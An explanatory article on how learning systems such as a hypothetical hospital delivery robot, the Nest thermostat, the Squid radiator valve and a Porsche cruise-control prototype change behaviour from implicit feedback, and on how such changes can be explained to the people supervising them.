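# Explaining to human operators why an adaptive system's behaviour has changed when it learns from implicit feedback

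## How behaviour changes without a single cause, and what an operator needs to be told

Many programs and machines adapt to the people who use them. A music service plays more of what its listeners let run to the end, and a phone keyboard moves a name up its list of suggestions once its owner has typed it a few times. Such systems learn much of this from ordinary behaviour that nobody meant as an instruction, and the effect builds up over days or weeks. When the system's behaviour changes, the person in charge of it wants to know why, and often no single event explains it. How to answer that person is relevant to several fields: the study of recommender systems (software that picks films, songs or products for a user), the engineering of software that reconfigures itself, the philosophy of explanation, and explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make AI systems' output intelligible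 to people.

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement given on purpose, such as a star rating for a film. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour from which a system infers approval or preference, although the person did not intend it as an instruction, such as skipping a song after ten seconds. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that implicit feedback is far more plentiful because it comes with normal use. It is also harder to interpret, because a click can be an accident, a purchase can be a present for someone else, and a person who ignores an item may never have seen it. The two kinds are not perfectly distinct. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes users who deliberately use everyday actions to steer what a platform shows them. The software records these users' clicks but not the intention that separates them from ordinary implicit feedback.

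An *adaptive system*, such as a phone keyboard, changes its later behaviour in response to what it observes while in use. A *behaviour change* is a lasting difference in what the system does in the same situation. A keyboard that used to offer "Anna" after "Dear" and now always offers "all" has changed its behaviour. The *operator* is the person responsible for supervising the system and stepping in, such as a dispatcher who watches over warehouse robots. At home or in a car, the operator is also the user. For example, the Nest thermostat, which learns even from a setting that people leave alone, is supervised only by the people who live with it.

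### A robot that changes its route

Take an invented case, simpler than any real product. A delivery robot carries supplies from a hospital's store room to a ward, either by the main corridor (route A) or by the service lift (route B). Door sensors register each porter who takes a trolley by the lift, and the robot's software treats every such trip as a sign that B is the better way. The porters know nothing of this; they are moving linen. The software keeps a score w for route B, which starts at 0.2, and each signal closes a tenth of the gap between the score and 1:

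w = w + 0.1(1 − w)

When w passes 0.5, the robot changes from A to B.

| Signals so far | Score w | Rise from the latest signal | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | – | A |
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.080 | A |
| 2 | 0.352 | 0.072 | A |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.065 | A |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.058 | A |
| 5 | 0.528 | 0.052 | B |
| 6 | 0.575 | 0.047 | B |

Suppose the first four trips fall between Monday and Wednesday and the fifth on Thursday afternoon. The robot's next delivery goes by the lift. An operator who opens the log sees that a porter made a trip a few minutes before the change and concludes that this trip caused it.

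Attributing the change to Thursday's signal is misleading. That fifth signal raised the score by less than any signal before it. The order of the signals didn't affect the total either, because the score after n signals is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ regardless of which porter came first. If any one of the five porters had stayed away, the score would be 0.475 and the robot would still be using the corridor. Thursday's trip differs from Monday's only in that the score was already close to the threshold when it came. An operator who trusts the log might delete Thursday's signal and think the problem was solved, but the next trolley would send the robot back to the lift.

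Verena Klös, who works on self-adaptive software, distinguishes the trigger of an adaptation from its cause in her contribution to the seminar report of Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*. The trigger, which in her systems is a violated goal, is recorded. She suggests that the cause might be more interesting, but that finding it would take further work on the different histories that led to the same adaptation. Her systems learn from the measured effects of their own actions, not from users' behaviour, but the same distinction applies here, with Thursday's porter as the trigger.

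People may still see the trigger as the cause. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, reports that people who imagine how an outcome could have been avoided tend to undo recent events rather than older ones. The experiments used short stories and role play, not operators reading a log. One also found little preference for the recent event when both candidates were of the same type, as five identical trolley trips are. So the layout of the log may mislead operators as much as their own bias towards recent events does.

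### Sharing the credit

A more careful operator tests each signal by asking whether the robot would have switched without it. After five signals, every one passes the test: take any away and the robot stays on A. That makes five causes, each indispensable. On Friday a sixth porter uses the lift and the score rises to 0.575. Ask now why the robot is on route B, and run the test again. Without any one of the six signals the score would be 0.528, and the robot would be on B regardless. All six fail, so by this test the robot's being on B has no cause at all. Yet take away any two and the score drops to 0.475, which puts the robot back in the corridor. (The timing is another matter. Without one of the first five signals the switch would have come on Friday, so "why Thursday?" still has causes when "why route B?" has run out of them.)

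The same gap appears whenever an outcome has more causes than it needed. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a score for how far one moving agent restricts another's options. When two agents close in on a third between them, and either alone would have left it no way out, each scores zero. The paper leaves such cases to measures of group responsibility.

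Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the problem with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes for him is a cause of the victory, because changing any one of them would have reversed the result. If he wins 11–0, changing a single vote would have made no difference, so the simple test finds no cause. The paper instead counts a vote as a cause if some change to the other votes would make it decisive. It defines the degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed, so each winning voter has degree 1 at 6–5 and 1/6 at 11–0. For the robot after five signals, N is 0 and each signal has degree 1. After six, one other signal must be removed before any given signal becomes decisive, so each has degree 1/2. After ten, each would have degree 1/6.

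This measure has some support from psychology. Miller reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which teams counted triangles in pictures and then rated each player's responsibility for winning or losing. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the ratings better than the simple test did. But its values are not shares of responsibility, because six signals at 1/2 each add up to 3, not 1.

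An operator who wants shares that sum to one needs another rule, and a common one is the Shapley value. It averages what each signal contributes when it is added, over every possible order of adding the signals. The robot's signals are all alike, so each gets 1/5 after five signals and 1/6 after six. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) compares the two measures. The degree of responsibility depends on the smallest number of changes that would make an event decisive and ignores how many such combinations of changes exist, while the Shapley value averages over all of them. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, but also notes the philosopher Cooper's view that collective responsibility cannot always be divided.

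Another option is to leave the credit undivided and name the smallest group of signals whose removal would reverse the outcome. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) does this for the training examples behind a model's prediction, and other data attribution methods face the same choice between naming a group and dividing credit into shares. For the robot on Friday, the smallest group is any two of the six signals, so there are fifteen equally good answers. An honest explanation for the operator would be something like "six trolley trips, of which five would have been enough".

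The robot is a simpler case than many systems because the porters' routes don't depend on what it does, so removing one signal from its history leaves the others in place. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) deals with assistants that decide for themselves when to offer help. Such an assistant registers a rejection after a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent it cannot observe whether the user needed help. Its earlier behaviour therefore determines which signals it receives later. Without an early signal, some of the later ones would never have occurred, and nobody can identify those from the log alone.

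### Three questions, and how much to tell

An operator who finds the robot waiting at the service lift has three questions, and each needs different evidence. The first is whether the system has changed or today is an exception, which requires comparing several trips in the same situation before and after the suspected change. The second is what is different, including whether the change affects all deliveries or only those to this ward. The third is why the behaviour changed, which requires the history. The first question is less simple than it sounds, because the score began to move with Monday's first trolley while the robot's route stayed the same for three more days.

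In *Identifying Explanation Needs*, Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) asked 66 people to recall moments when they wanted an explanation from software they had recently used. Among triggers within the software, the most common was unusual behaviour, such as a navigation system proposing a different route from the usual one. When an update alters a function, users may need to know what has changed, why, and how to use it now. The respondents were everyday users relying on memory, and the survey did not single out software that learns. Some people who could not understand a result repeated the action, apparently to work it out by trial and error. If a system learns from behaviour, repeating an action also gives it a new signal to learn from.

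Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, coined the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, explain that it can arise because nobody kept the relevant records, because the user cannot reach them in the time available, or because the user finds them too detailed or too technical to use. Their argument is philosophical, illustrated with a medical system. It grew out of a definition that compares two versions of a model, whereas a robot that learns from porters has, in effect, a new version after every trolley.

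Announcing each of those versions would not help. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that notice of every change overloads people, that giving no notice undermines justified reliance, and that freezing the system leaves it poorly suited to its surroundings as they change. They want thresholds to determine who is told about which changes. The operator should plainly be told about the robot's switch on Thursday. It is less clear whether the operator should have been warned on Wednesday, when the score was 0.475 and the switch was one trolley away. That depends on how serious a wrong route would be.

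### Four levels of abstraction

An explanation's *level of abstraction* is how far it is from the raw data. For an adaptive system, four levels cover most possible explanations.

| Level | An explanation of the robot's switch |
|---|---|
| Signals | Five porters took trolleys by the service lift between Monday and Thursday. |
| Learned values | The score for route B rose from 0.2 to 0.528 and passed the threshold of 0.5. |
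| Behaviour | The robot used to reach the ward by the main corridor; since Thursday it has gone by the lift. |
| Goals | The robot's purpose is to follow the route that porters prefer, and they now prefer the lift. |

The behavioural sentence describes what changed but not why. The sentence about goals reads best but is the most likely to be false. Suppose the porters took the lift because cleaners had blocked the corridor all week. Then they have no preference for the lift, and an explanation that cites one repeats the software's mistake. An operator who knows about the cleaners can catch the error only by seeing the signals. The score also shows how narrow the margin was when the robot switched.

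Miller urges researchers to adopt some scheme of levels, whether Aristotle's four kinds of cause or a later one, because the right answer depends on the level of the question. It also depends on who is asking. A working group at the seminar that Greenyer and colleagues documented imagined a driver whose navigation system leaves the motorway only to rejoin it at the next opportunity. The log of incoming traffic messages would be a perfect explanation for an engineer, but it is too low-level for most drivers, who only need to hear that there is an accident ahead, even though the log contains the same information. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) also distinguishes explanations by timing, separating those that accompany the behaviour, those that follow it, and forensic ones. A dispatcher dealing with a robot stuck at the lift door can get the list of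 porters later.

### The system's own past as the contrast

According to Miller's review, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, typically what they expected. An answer that addresses this comparison is a *contrastive explanation*. Philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. The bird's beak, feathers and wings all support the label, but they do not explain why it is a crow and not a magpie, because a magpie has them too. The answer has to cite a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring. Miller takes from the philosopher Lipton the rule that such an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

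Miller distinguishes "why P rather than Q?", where the foil Q never occurred, from "why P but Q?", where both occurred on different occasions. The second form suits a changed system better. An operator who had learned to expect the corridor can ask why the robot took the lift today but the corridor on Monday. The robot, the ward and the threshold of 0.5 were the same both times, so the answer can leave them out and cite the trolley trips. If the operator asks only why the robot took the lift rather than the corridor this afternoon, the answer is that w is 0.528 and the rule picks B above 0.5, which is correct but doesn't show that anything has changed.

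The explanation then depends largely on which earlier moment the operator has in mind. Five trolley trips took place between Monday morning and Thursday evening, but only one of them came after Wednesday evening, so an operator who compares Thursday evening with Wednesday evening will again get the last signal as the whole explanation. Lipton's rule allows this, so a designer who wants to avoid it has to fix the starting point, for instance at the moment when the score began to move.

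Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, which give the smallest change in the input that would have led to another outcome. "With one fewer trolley trip, the robot would still use the corridor" is counterfactual. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs when only two outcomes are possible, and the robot has only two routes. Not all questions are contrastive, according to Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites. They hold that curiosity produces plain questions with no foil and that contrastive questions typically come from surprise. On their view, an operator surprised by the robot's new route would typically ask a contrastive question.

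From the foil, the explainer can infer part of the asker's *mental model*, which is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why. The dispatcher's mental model may be as simple as "it uses the corridor, so if it is late, look there first", which was right until Thursday.

Experiments on changing systems try to measure *trust calibration*, which means matching a person's reliance on a system to how reliable the system is. A dispatcher who checks every delivery by a robot that never fails relies on it too little, and one who never checks a robot that often gets stuck relies on it too much. Ferrario and Hatherley observe that users become calibrated as they learn where a system's weaknesses are, and that their calibration won't necessarily keep up when the system changes. If the robot is now by the lift instead of the corridor, it may be just as dependable as before, but the dispatcher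 will still look for it in the wrong place.

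## The Nest thermostat, which learns from being adjusted and from being left alone

A programmable thermostat follows a timetable its owner enters. The Nest Learning Thermostat, which went on sale in the United States in October 2011, works out the timetable from how people use the dial. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, call it the country's first mass-market thermostat to use machine learning. Residents can supervise it only through a wall display and an app.

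### How the schedule forms

The makers never gave Yang and Newman or anyone else the details of the algorithm. *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), Nest Labs' white paper on the first major redesign of the learning software, describes the algorithm's principles, as do Google's help pages.

The thermostat starts with an empty schedule. In trials before the launch, Nest Labs tried a default schedule, but people over-corrected it so much that they wasted more energy than with no schedule. They also disliked the software turning the temperature down to a value they had never set, so the company limited the schedule to temperatures the customer had chosen. The software treats every turn of the dial as a preference for that temperature at that time on that day of the week.

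In the first days, each adjustment affects the schedule. Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, which covers the third-generation model and its predecessors, says this phase lasts about a week. After that, the schedule changes only when the software finds at least two similar adjustments, and the number of days it changes for depends on which days those adjustments were made.

| Two similar adjustments on | Days whose schedule changes |
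|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday |
| Two Mondays in a row | Every Monday |
| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

The rule in the last row can produce a change that is hard to trace. Someone who turns the heating down at nine on Friday and again on Saturday will find the house cooler at nine the next Wednesday, although nobody has touched the dial on a Wednesday. Anyone who knows the rule can easily attribute the change to those two adjustments, since both were necessary. A list of past adjustments is little help to someone who doesn't know the rule, because the two that matter are four and five days old and were made on other days of the week.

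Nest Labs gives an example from a real home. A user who installed the thermostat in mid-December preferred 72°F (about 22°C) at nine in the morning. A few weeks later the user kept turning it down to 69°F (about 20.5°C), and the redesigned software changed the nine o'clock setting to match. The company says the old software would have missed this change in preference. A one-sentence message such as "you have chosen 69 at this time on several mornings" would have explained the new setting to the user, but the company doesn't describe one.

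### Leaving the dial alone

Turning the dial is only partly implicit feedback. The person is setting the temperature for now, but the software also applies the change to later days, which the person may not have had in mind. Leaving the dial alone is more clearly implicit feedback. The 2014 software treats a lack of interaction as satisfaction with the current temperature, and also takes into account the room temperature and whether anyone is at home.

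Checking whether anyone is at home deals with the most obvious error, since people who are out can't object. But a resident who is at home may be asleep, or may put up with the temperature because changing it is a nuisance. One woman told Yang and Newman that her previous thermostat was so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, instead of raising the setting. If that thermostat had learned from being left alone, it would have recorded a temperature she found too cold as one she preferred.

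The effect of leaving the thermostat alone is also hard to explain. A log can list each adjustment with its time and value, but mornings without an adjustment are far more common, and no single one stands out. If the software holds 69°F partly because nobody touched the dial on forty mornings, an explanation that lists only the dial turns leaves out part of the cause. Outsiders cannot tell how large that part is, because Nest Labs does not disclose how much weight the software gives to inaction.

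### The company's own trial

Nest Labs tested the redesign of its own product for six weeks in late summer, when most participants were using air conditioning. It told all of them that they were getting a new version of the learning software but gave half of them the original. On average, those with the new algorithm adjusted the temperature 8% less often (30.74 times against 33.31) and edited the schedule 31% less often (1.16 times against 1.69). The company does not report the number of participants or a test of statistical significance. It measured how often people intervened and which version they preferred, but not whether they understood what the thermostat had learned.

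The trial and the algorithm both rely on the assumption that people who intervene less are better served, but people who have given up correcting a thermostat also intervene less. A survey after the trial provides some evidence that people had not simply given up, because 46% of those with the new algorithm preferred it and only 16% preferred the old one. However, in the placebo group, whose algorithm had not changed, 36% preferred the "new" version and 14% preferred the previous one. Some of them may have noticed real differences, for instance if the trial made their thermostats learn afresh in a different season. Even so, half the group preferred one version of identical software over the other, so a resident's impression that the thermostat now learns differently is weak evidence that it does.

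### A visitor's preference becomes the routine

Yang and Newman studied the Nest before its redesign. Between February and September 2012, they interviewed 23 people from 19 households in eight American states. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when they came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it, and uploaded screenshots of the schedule. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men. Most participants were affluent and technically skilled, and many were software developers, so unfamiliarity with computers is unlikely to explain their difficulties.

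Most participants liked the Nest, mainly for its looks and remote control. Yang and Newman list nine, many of whom kept regular hours, who found that the learning feature remembered their settings well enough, and eight who found that it didn't work well.

One of the eight, a software designer in California, was content with the thermostat in February, but by August he was considering uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter had come to visit, and since she disliked hot weather, the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat learned the lower setting as if they wanted it every day. He could not train it to do otherwise, and told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

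Nothing in the dial data distinguishes a guest's stay from a new habit. A low setting on two consecutive days looks the same whether the reason is a visitor, a fever or a lasting change of mind. The later rule, which requires two similar adjustments, filters out one odd evening but not a week-long visit. Yang and Newman concede that the Nest could have used more data, such as the presence of guests or the weather outside. They argue that this would not eliminate the problem, because some behaviour is unpredictable and some events are too rare to form a pattern.

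A weakness of this evidence is that this man kept no diary for the study, so the link between the visit and the schedule is his own reconstruction. It fits what he knew of the software, but he couldn't check it because the Nest provided no explanation of its behaviour.

Other participants' explanations were less reliable. An optometrist noticed that Auto-Away, which saves energy when the motion sensor has detected nobody for about two hours, had stopped switching on. He thought he had taught it to stay off by telling it too often that he was still at home. Months later he concluded that the thermostat was poorly placed for detecting movement. Another man deleted the temporary settings that the Nest had remembered. It then stopped updating his schedule, and he assumed he had done something wrong. By then he had also entered his whole schedule by hand. Google's *Change the temperature to update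 the thermostat schedule* now states that the software leaves manual changes to the schedule alone, which might explain what he saw if the 2012 software already did this.

### Workarounds and three proposals

Few participants switched the learning off. Several checked the schedule from time to time and deleted whatever looked wrong. One father entered a schedule by hand to keep his family's habits out of it. The man whose schedule later stopped updating had played with the dial for the first week and got a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and from then on adjusted the temperature no more than three times a day. He now made his adjustments with the learning in mind, like the platform users who steer with their clicks.

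Yang and Newman end with three design proposals, which they did not test. *Exception flagging* would leave ordinary learning as it is and let people mark an input that the software should ignore. The family in California could have marked the days of the visit. A button for this is easy to build, but people don't always know that a change is temporary when they turn the dial. They may realize it later, so designers would have to choose a good time for the thermostat to prompt them.

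The second proposal, *incidental intelligibility*, is based on the finding that people wanted to understand the Nest only when something went wrong. Few will study how a thermostat learns for its own sake, so designers should put small pieces of explanation into the things people do anyway. For example, the display could show "two days like this will change your schedule" as the user turns the dial.

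*Constrained engagement* means asking for people's attention occasionally, without overwhelming them. Residents know about guests and plans that no sensor records, but they may one day own dozens of devices that need such information. Yang and Newman thought the Nest mostly got this right. Its pleasant controls and its record of when the heating or cooling had run prompted people to look at it. But their interest faded once the schedule had settled, and a household that has stopped looking will notice a later change only when somebody is too cold.

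### Explanations meant to stop people fiddling

Researchers in London tried out explanations for a different kind of heating, a hybrid heat pump that switches between electricity and gas and may heat earlier or later than usual to suit the power grid. Skrebe and Stumpf (2017) took 14 people through five imagined situations, such as waking at five in the morning in a room that was already warm, in *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems*. Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues (2018) later reported in *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior* that these participants wanted to intervene when they were uncomfortable or the system did something unexpected, but that a suitable explanation could dissuade them.

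Stumpf and colleagues then ran an experiment with 60 people in four groups of 15. Each group saw five simulated heating scenarios with a text explanation, a graph, both or neither. The text for preheating, for example, gave the temperature the home would reach and by when, and named the factors behind the decision, such as how well the home holds its heat. Explanations, especially text, improved the understanding participants demonstrated in their own words. They had no significant effect on how well participants felt they understood the system or on how much they trusted it, and these two measures were strongly correlated.

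The participants were members of the public judging a simulated system that had not changed its behaviour. It optimised heating around a schedule the user had set and did not learn it from implicit feedback. The researchers' aim also fits a learning thermostat badly. If the software learns from overrides and counts their absence as approval, an explanation that persuades a resident not to override the thermostat also removes the correction from the data, and the software will keep the temperature the resident didn't want.

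### Squid, a model that residents could inspect

McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, explained a system that does learn from its residents' adjustments. They fitted a smart valve to one radiator in each of ten English homes, where 18 adults used it for seven weeks in early 2023. The software, called Squid, relates the temperature people choose to the price of energy at that moment. In the study the price changed every half-hour, but it came from old data and nobody actually paid it. Squid represents a resident's preference as a straight line:

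temperature = b + s × price

Here b is the temperature the resident would want if energy were free, and s is the price sensitivity, the change in degrees for each extra penny per kilowatt-hour. Squid starts with b = 22°C and s = −0.245, which gives about 19°C at 12.5 pence, the average price in the study. When someone changes the temperature, Squid keeps the chosen value for an hour and shifts the line towards it. Squid has separate lines for nights, mornings, weekdays, evenings and weekends, and the adjustment changes only the one in use.

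Suppose a resident finds 19°C too cold and sets 21°C while the price is 12.5 pence. With the published formulas and starting values, the new line gives 19.7°C at that price. At 35 pence, the highest possible price, it gives 15.1°C instead of 13.4°C, so a single adjustment has changed the heating at a price the resident may never have experienced.

Residents could inspect all of this. A page of four charts let them step back through their past adjustments one at a time and see how much each had moved the line and changed the resulting temperatures. A log described every adjustment and every model update in words, and a gauge showed the price sensitivity.

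Few people used the charts. After the first phase, residents ranked six parts of the app from 6 for the most used to 1 for the least. The charts came last, with a mean of 1.46, and the log second to last, with 2.15. These rankings are residents' own estimates, because the researchers accidentally spoiled the records of page visits. One man called information pointless if it didn't lead him to do something. Another thought four graphs were too much for a radiator, and a third didn't want to know how the software worked as long as he was comfortable. The tablets the researchers handed out were also too small to show all four charts at once.

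McAreavey and colleagues found that residents mostly understood Squid's inputs and outputs. They did better than users in an earlier study of a similar system, SmartThermo, several of whom wrongly believed that it learned their preferences by time of day. But there was no particular evidence that Squid's users understood how the model was updated, which they would need to know to explain a behaviour change. Two of them could not see how Squid had arrived at a preferred temperature for free energy that they had never set. Another remarked that people adjusting the heating don't register that the change will apply later. SmartThermo's confirmation button was labelled "Save & Learn", while Squid's was labelled only "Save". The longer label is an example of incidental intelligibility, and McAreavey and colleagues suspect in hindsight that it would have helped.

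In the last four weeks, the residents had a reason to look for causes. The researchers trained them to recognise attacks on the software, staged six in each home and paid £10 for each one the residents diagnosed. In four of the attacks, the researchers fed in 40 false adjustments between 7.5 and 10°C, and in two of those four they also hid the false entries from the log. In the remaining two attacks, they tripled the energy price for five hours. The log became one of the most used parts of the app, while the charts remained the least used. Many residents scanned the log for adjustments that nobody at home had made. This works when the false entries are visible, but not when they are hidden or when the price is the cause.

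The simpler explanations helped in some cases. One woman saw a setting of 15°C and suspected an attack, then checked a chart of temperature against price and found that 15°C was what the system had learned to set for her at 30 pence. Other residents took any unusual reading on the gauge as proof of an attack. Two noticed that their own frequent adjustments could move the gauge as far as an attack could, so they could not tell an intruder's effect from their own.

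Residents usually dealt with unwanted behaviour by resetting the software. On average, they reset single profiles 0.7 times in the first phase and 6.1 times in the second. A reset removes that behaviour, but it also clears the adjustments that the charts could have displayed. One man eventually gave up retraining the software because another attack would force him to start again.

Participants may have made little use of the charts partly because the stakes were low. The system controlled one radiator, the prices were fictitious, and one participant said she would have paid more attention if it had controlled every radiator in the home. All ten households were middle class, and the researchers recruited nine of them through personal contacts.

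### What a current Nest tells its owner

*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, still lists "automation versus agency" among the field's main tensions and calls for automation that stays visible and correctable. It also lists a tension between personalisation and negotiation within a household. This complicates any explanation of a learned schedule, because "you prefer 69 in the morning" may be true of one resident but not of the others.

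The fourth-generation Nest gives its owners more information than the model Yang and Newman studied. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, when someone adjusts the temperature, a message appears saying that the thermostat is learning from the change. This is close to what Yang and Newman meant by incidental intelligibility. Once the software has learned enough to alter the schedule, the owner may get a notice that it has updated a preset temperature, moved a scheduled event or added one. The software can also add energy-saving temperatures based on the phone's location or the motion sensor, signals that people give without touching the thermostat.

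These notices show the owner what has changed, but Google describes none that lists the adjustments behind the change. A family whose guest has just left might read that a preset has dropped without being reminded of the evenings when they lowered it for her. Owners who want more control can choose a mode in which the software only suggests changes and they accept or reject each one. A rejection is explicit feedback and would have kept the daughter's temperature out of the schedule in California. However, it applies to the proposed change, and Google does not explain whether the adjustments that prompted the suggestion still count towards the next one. Google offers a reset for households whose routine has changed significantly. It erases the learned preferences and cannot be undone.

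## A driving assistant that learns from the driver's interventions

Ordinary cruise control holds the speed the driver sets. Porsche sells a version that calculates the speed from a map of the road ahead and slows down automatically for bends, roundabouts and lower speed limits. The driver still steers and has to watch the road. Unless the driver intervenes, the system stays at or below the legal limit. It slows down early enough to reach a lower limit exactly at the sign, and it accelerates only after passing the sign for a higher one.

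Many drivers would like a slightly different speed, so they press the accelerator or the brake, or change the set speed with a lever, and then let the function carry on. The production version doesn't store these corrections, so a commuter has to make them again the next morning. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that stores them and revises its speeds after every drive, and reports a test with 43 drivers in a simulator.

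### Why drivers intervene

Like turning the Nest's dial, pressing the pedal is meant to change what happens now. Whether it also shows a lasting preference depends on the driver's reason for pressing it, which the pedal data don't include.

In an earlier study on real roads, *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers why they intervened. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week with the production function, and after each intervention they used a phone in the car to report what they had done and why. They intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, or once every 1.7 minutes.

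Averaged across drivers, 53.7% of the interventions came from personal preference, such as wanting to take a roundabout faster. Another 27.7% were responses to traffic that the function can't handle, such as stopping at a red light, 12.3% corrected wrong data, such as a misread speed sign, and 2.3% were unintentional. A system that learned from every intervention would therefore misclassify at least two in five as preferences.

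The preferences also differed by driver and by place. Six of the 17 drivers accounted for over 80% of the cases where a driver delayed slowing down for a lower speed limit. *Adjustment of an Assisted Driving Function Based on Driver-Initiated Takeovers* (Schwager, Svaral et al., 2024) found that drivers intervened consistently at 24.9% of unique locations. A driver might speed up in one bend on the way to work but not intervene in similar ones. The learning version therefore changes the speed only where the driver intervened and doesn't try to learn a general driving style.

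### How a pedal press becomes a new speed

The function plans a *speed profile*, which gives a target speed for each point on the route. Copying the driver's own speed into this profile would be the simplest way to learn, but drivers react late. *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback* (Schwager, 2026) reports that dissatisfied drivers also tend to press the pedal much harder than necessary. Braking is particularly abrupt. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that braking rises sharply around a takeover, peaks shortly afterwards and then declines. A car that copied this pattern would brake just as abruptly at the same spot on every later trip.

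The algorithm therefore reworks each pedal intervention before learning from it. It begins by stretching the intervention backwards along the road, to cover the part where the driver was already dissatisfied but hadn't yet reacted. If the intervention ends at dₙ, each point dᵢ within it moves to

dᵢ′ = dᵢ − 0.5 × (dₙ − dᵢ)

The end of the intervention stays where it is, and the start moves back by half the intervention's length. If a driver presses the accelerator from the 1,000-metre mark to the 1,100-metre mark, the start moves to 950 metres. The start never moves further than the car travels in three seconds, and it moves less near sharp bends, where stretching the intervention could overwrite braking that the car needs.

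The stretched intervention then has to fit the speeds around it. Suppose the car was slowing from 76 km/h at 950 metres to 72 km/h at 1,000 metres when the driver pressed the pedal. Stretching the intervention would put the 72 km/h at 950 metres, creating a sudden drop of 4 km/h. The algorithm adds 4 km/h at that point and reduces the correction steadily to zero by the end of the intervention. It then averages the result with the current profile to compensate for overreaction and smooths the average with a filter. The next drive starts from this new profile.

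Schwager considers speed changes made with the lever more deliberate than pedal presses, so the algorithm adopts the chosen speed without averaging. If the driver sets it within four seconds of entering a new speed limit, the algorithm applies it to the whole section. The message "You set 70 here on your last drive" would explain the resulting behaviour almost completely, but behaviour learned from pedal presses is harder to explain.

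### Why no single drive explains the new speed

Take a point where the profile has a target of 70 km/h and a driver who presses up to 80 on every drive. Leaving aside the stretching and smoothing, the averaging step gives these values:

| Drive | Target during the drive (km/h) | Driver's speed (km/h) | New target (km/h) | Rise (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| 2 | 75 | 80 | 77.5 | 2.5 |
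| 3 | 77.5 | 80 | 78.75 | 1.25 |

On the fourth drive, the car's target speed is 78.75 km/h, which the driver never chose. The target has risen by 8.75 km/h, and the latest press accounts for only 1.25 km/h of that. If any one of the three presses were missing and the other two stayed the same, the target would be 77.5 km/h.

But the other two might not have stayed the same, because a driver, unlike the hospital porters, responds to what the machine does. Someone who is content with 77.5 km/h will not press the pedal on the third drive. The order of the presses also matters here, because the latest one makes up half of the new target. If the driver reaches 90 km/h on the first drive and 80 on the next two, the target ends at 80, but if the 90 comes last, it ends at 83.75.

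A driver looking for the cause may also look in the wrong place, because the stretching can make the car speed up before it reaches the point where the driver used to press the pedal.

The car's history is easier to explain than the Nest's in one respect. The Nest counts an untouched dial as approval, but the car's speed profile changes only when the driver intervenes, so a list of the interventions would include everything that had changed it.

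### The simulator study

The 46 participants in the simulator study were also Porsche employees, and all regularly used driver assistance. Two felt unwell in the simulator, and a technical fault spoiled one other participant's data. The route, a winding 4.5 km country road with no other traffic, took about three and a half minutes to drive.

After two introductory drives, each participant drove three times with the ordinary function (system A), rated it, and then did the same with the learning version (system B). They could intervene as they liked on the first two drives with each system, but not on the third. Before each person drove with system B, the researchers trained it on that person's second drive with system A.

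| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the system (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Driving time under any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Driving time under a pedal intervention | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Driving time under a changed set speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and 40 of the 43 participants preferred the speed profile of system B. The way the researchers counted interventions explains part of the drop in the last row. With system A, drivers had to enter the same set speed again on every drive, and it counted as an intervention for as long as it was active. Once system B adopted the setting, it no longer counted. But the system is meant to spare drivers this repetition, and the time spent on the pedals also fell by almost half.

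The study has several weaknesses. The participants rated their own employer's prototype, and everyone drove system A first, so practice may have favoured system B. Schwager replies that participants had completed five drives with system A before rating it, and that a customer would also start with the ordinary function. The researchers planned only an hour for each session to avoid fatigue and motion sickness. Participants were still intervening on their second drive with system B, and it would take a longer study to find out whether they ever stop.

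It is also uncertain how well the number of interventions measures satisfaction. In the road study, drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied (rank correlation −0.60). Schwager found the same tendency in the simulator, but it was not statistically significant. Some participants said they had intervened less on their first drive with each system because they wanted to watch what it did.

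### Good speeds without an explanation

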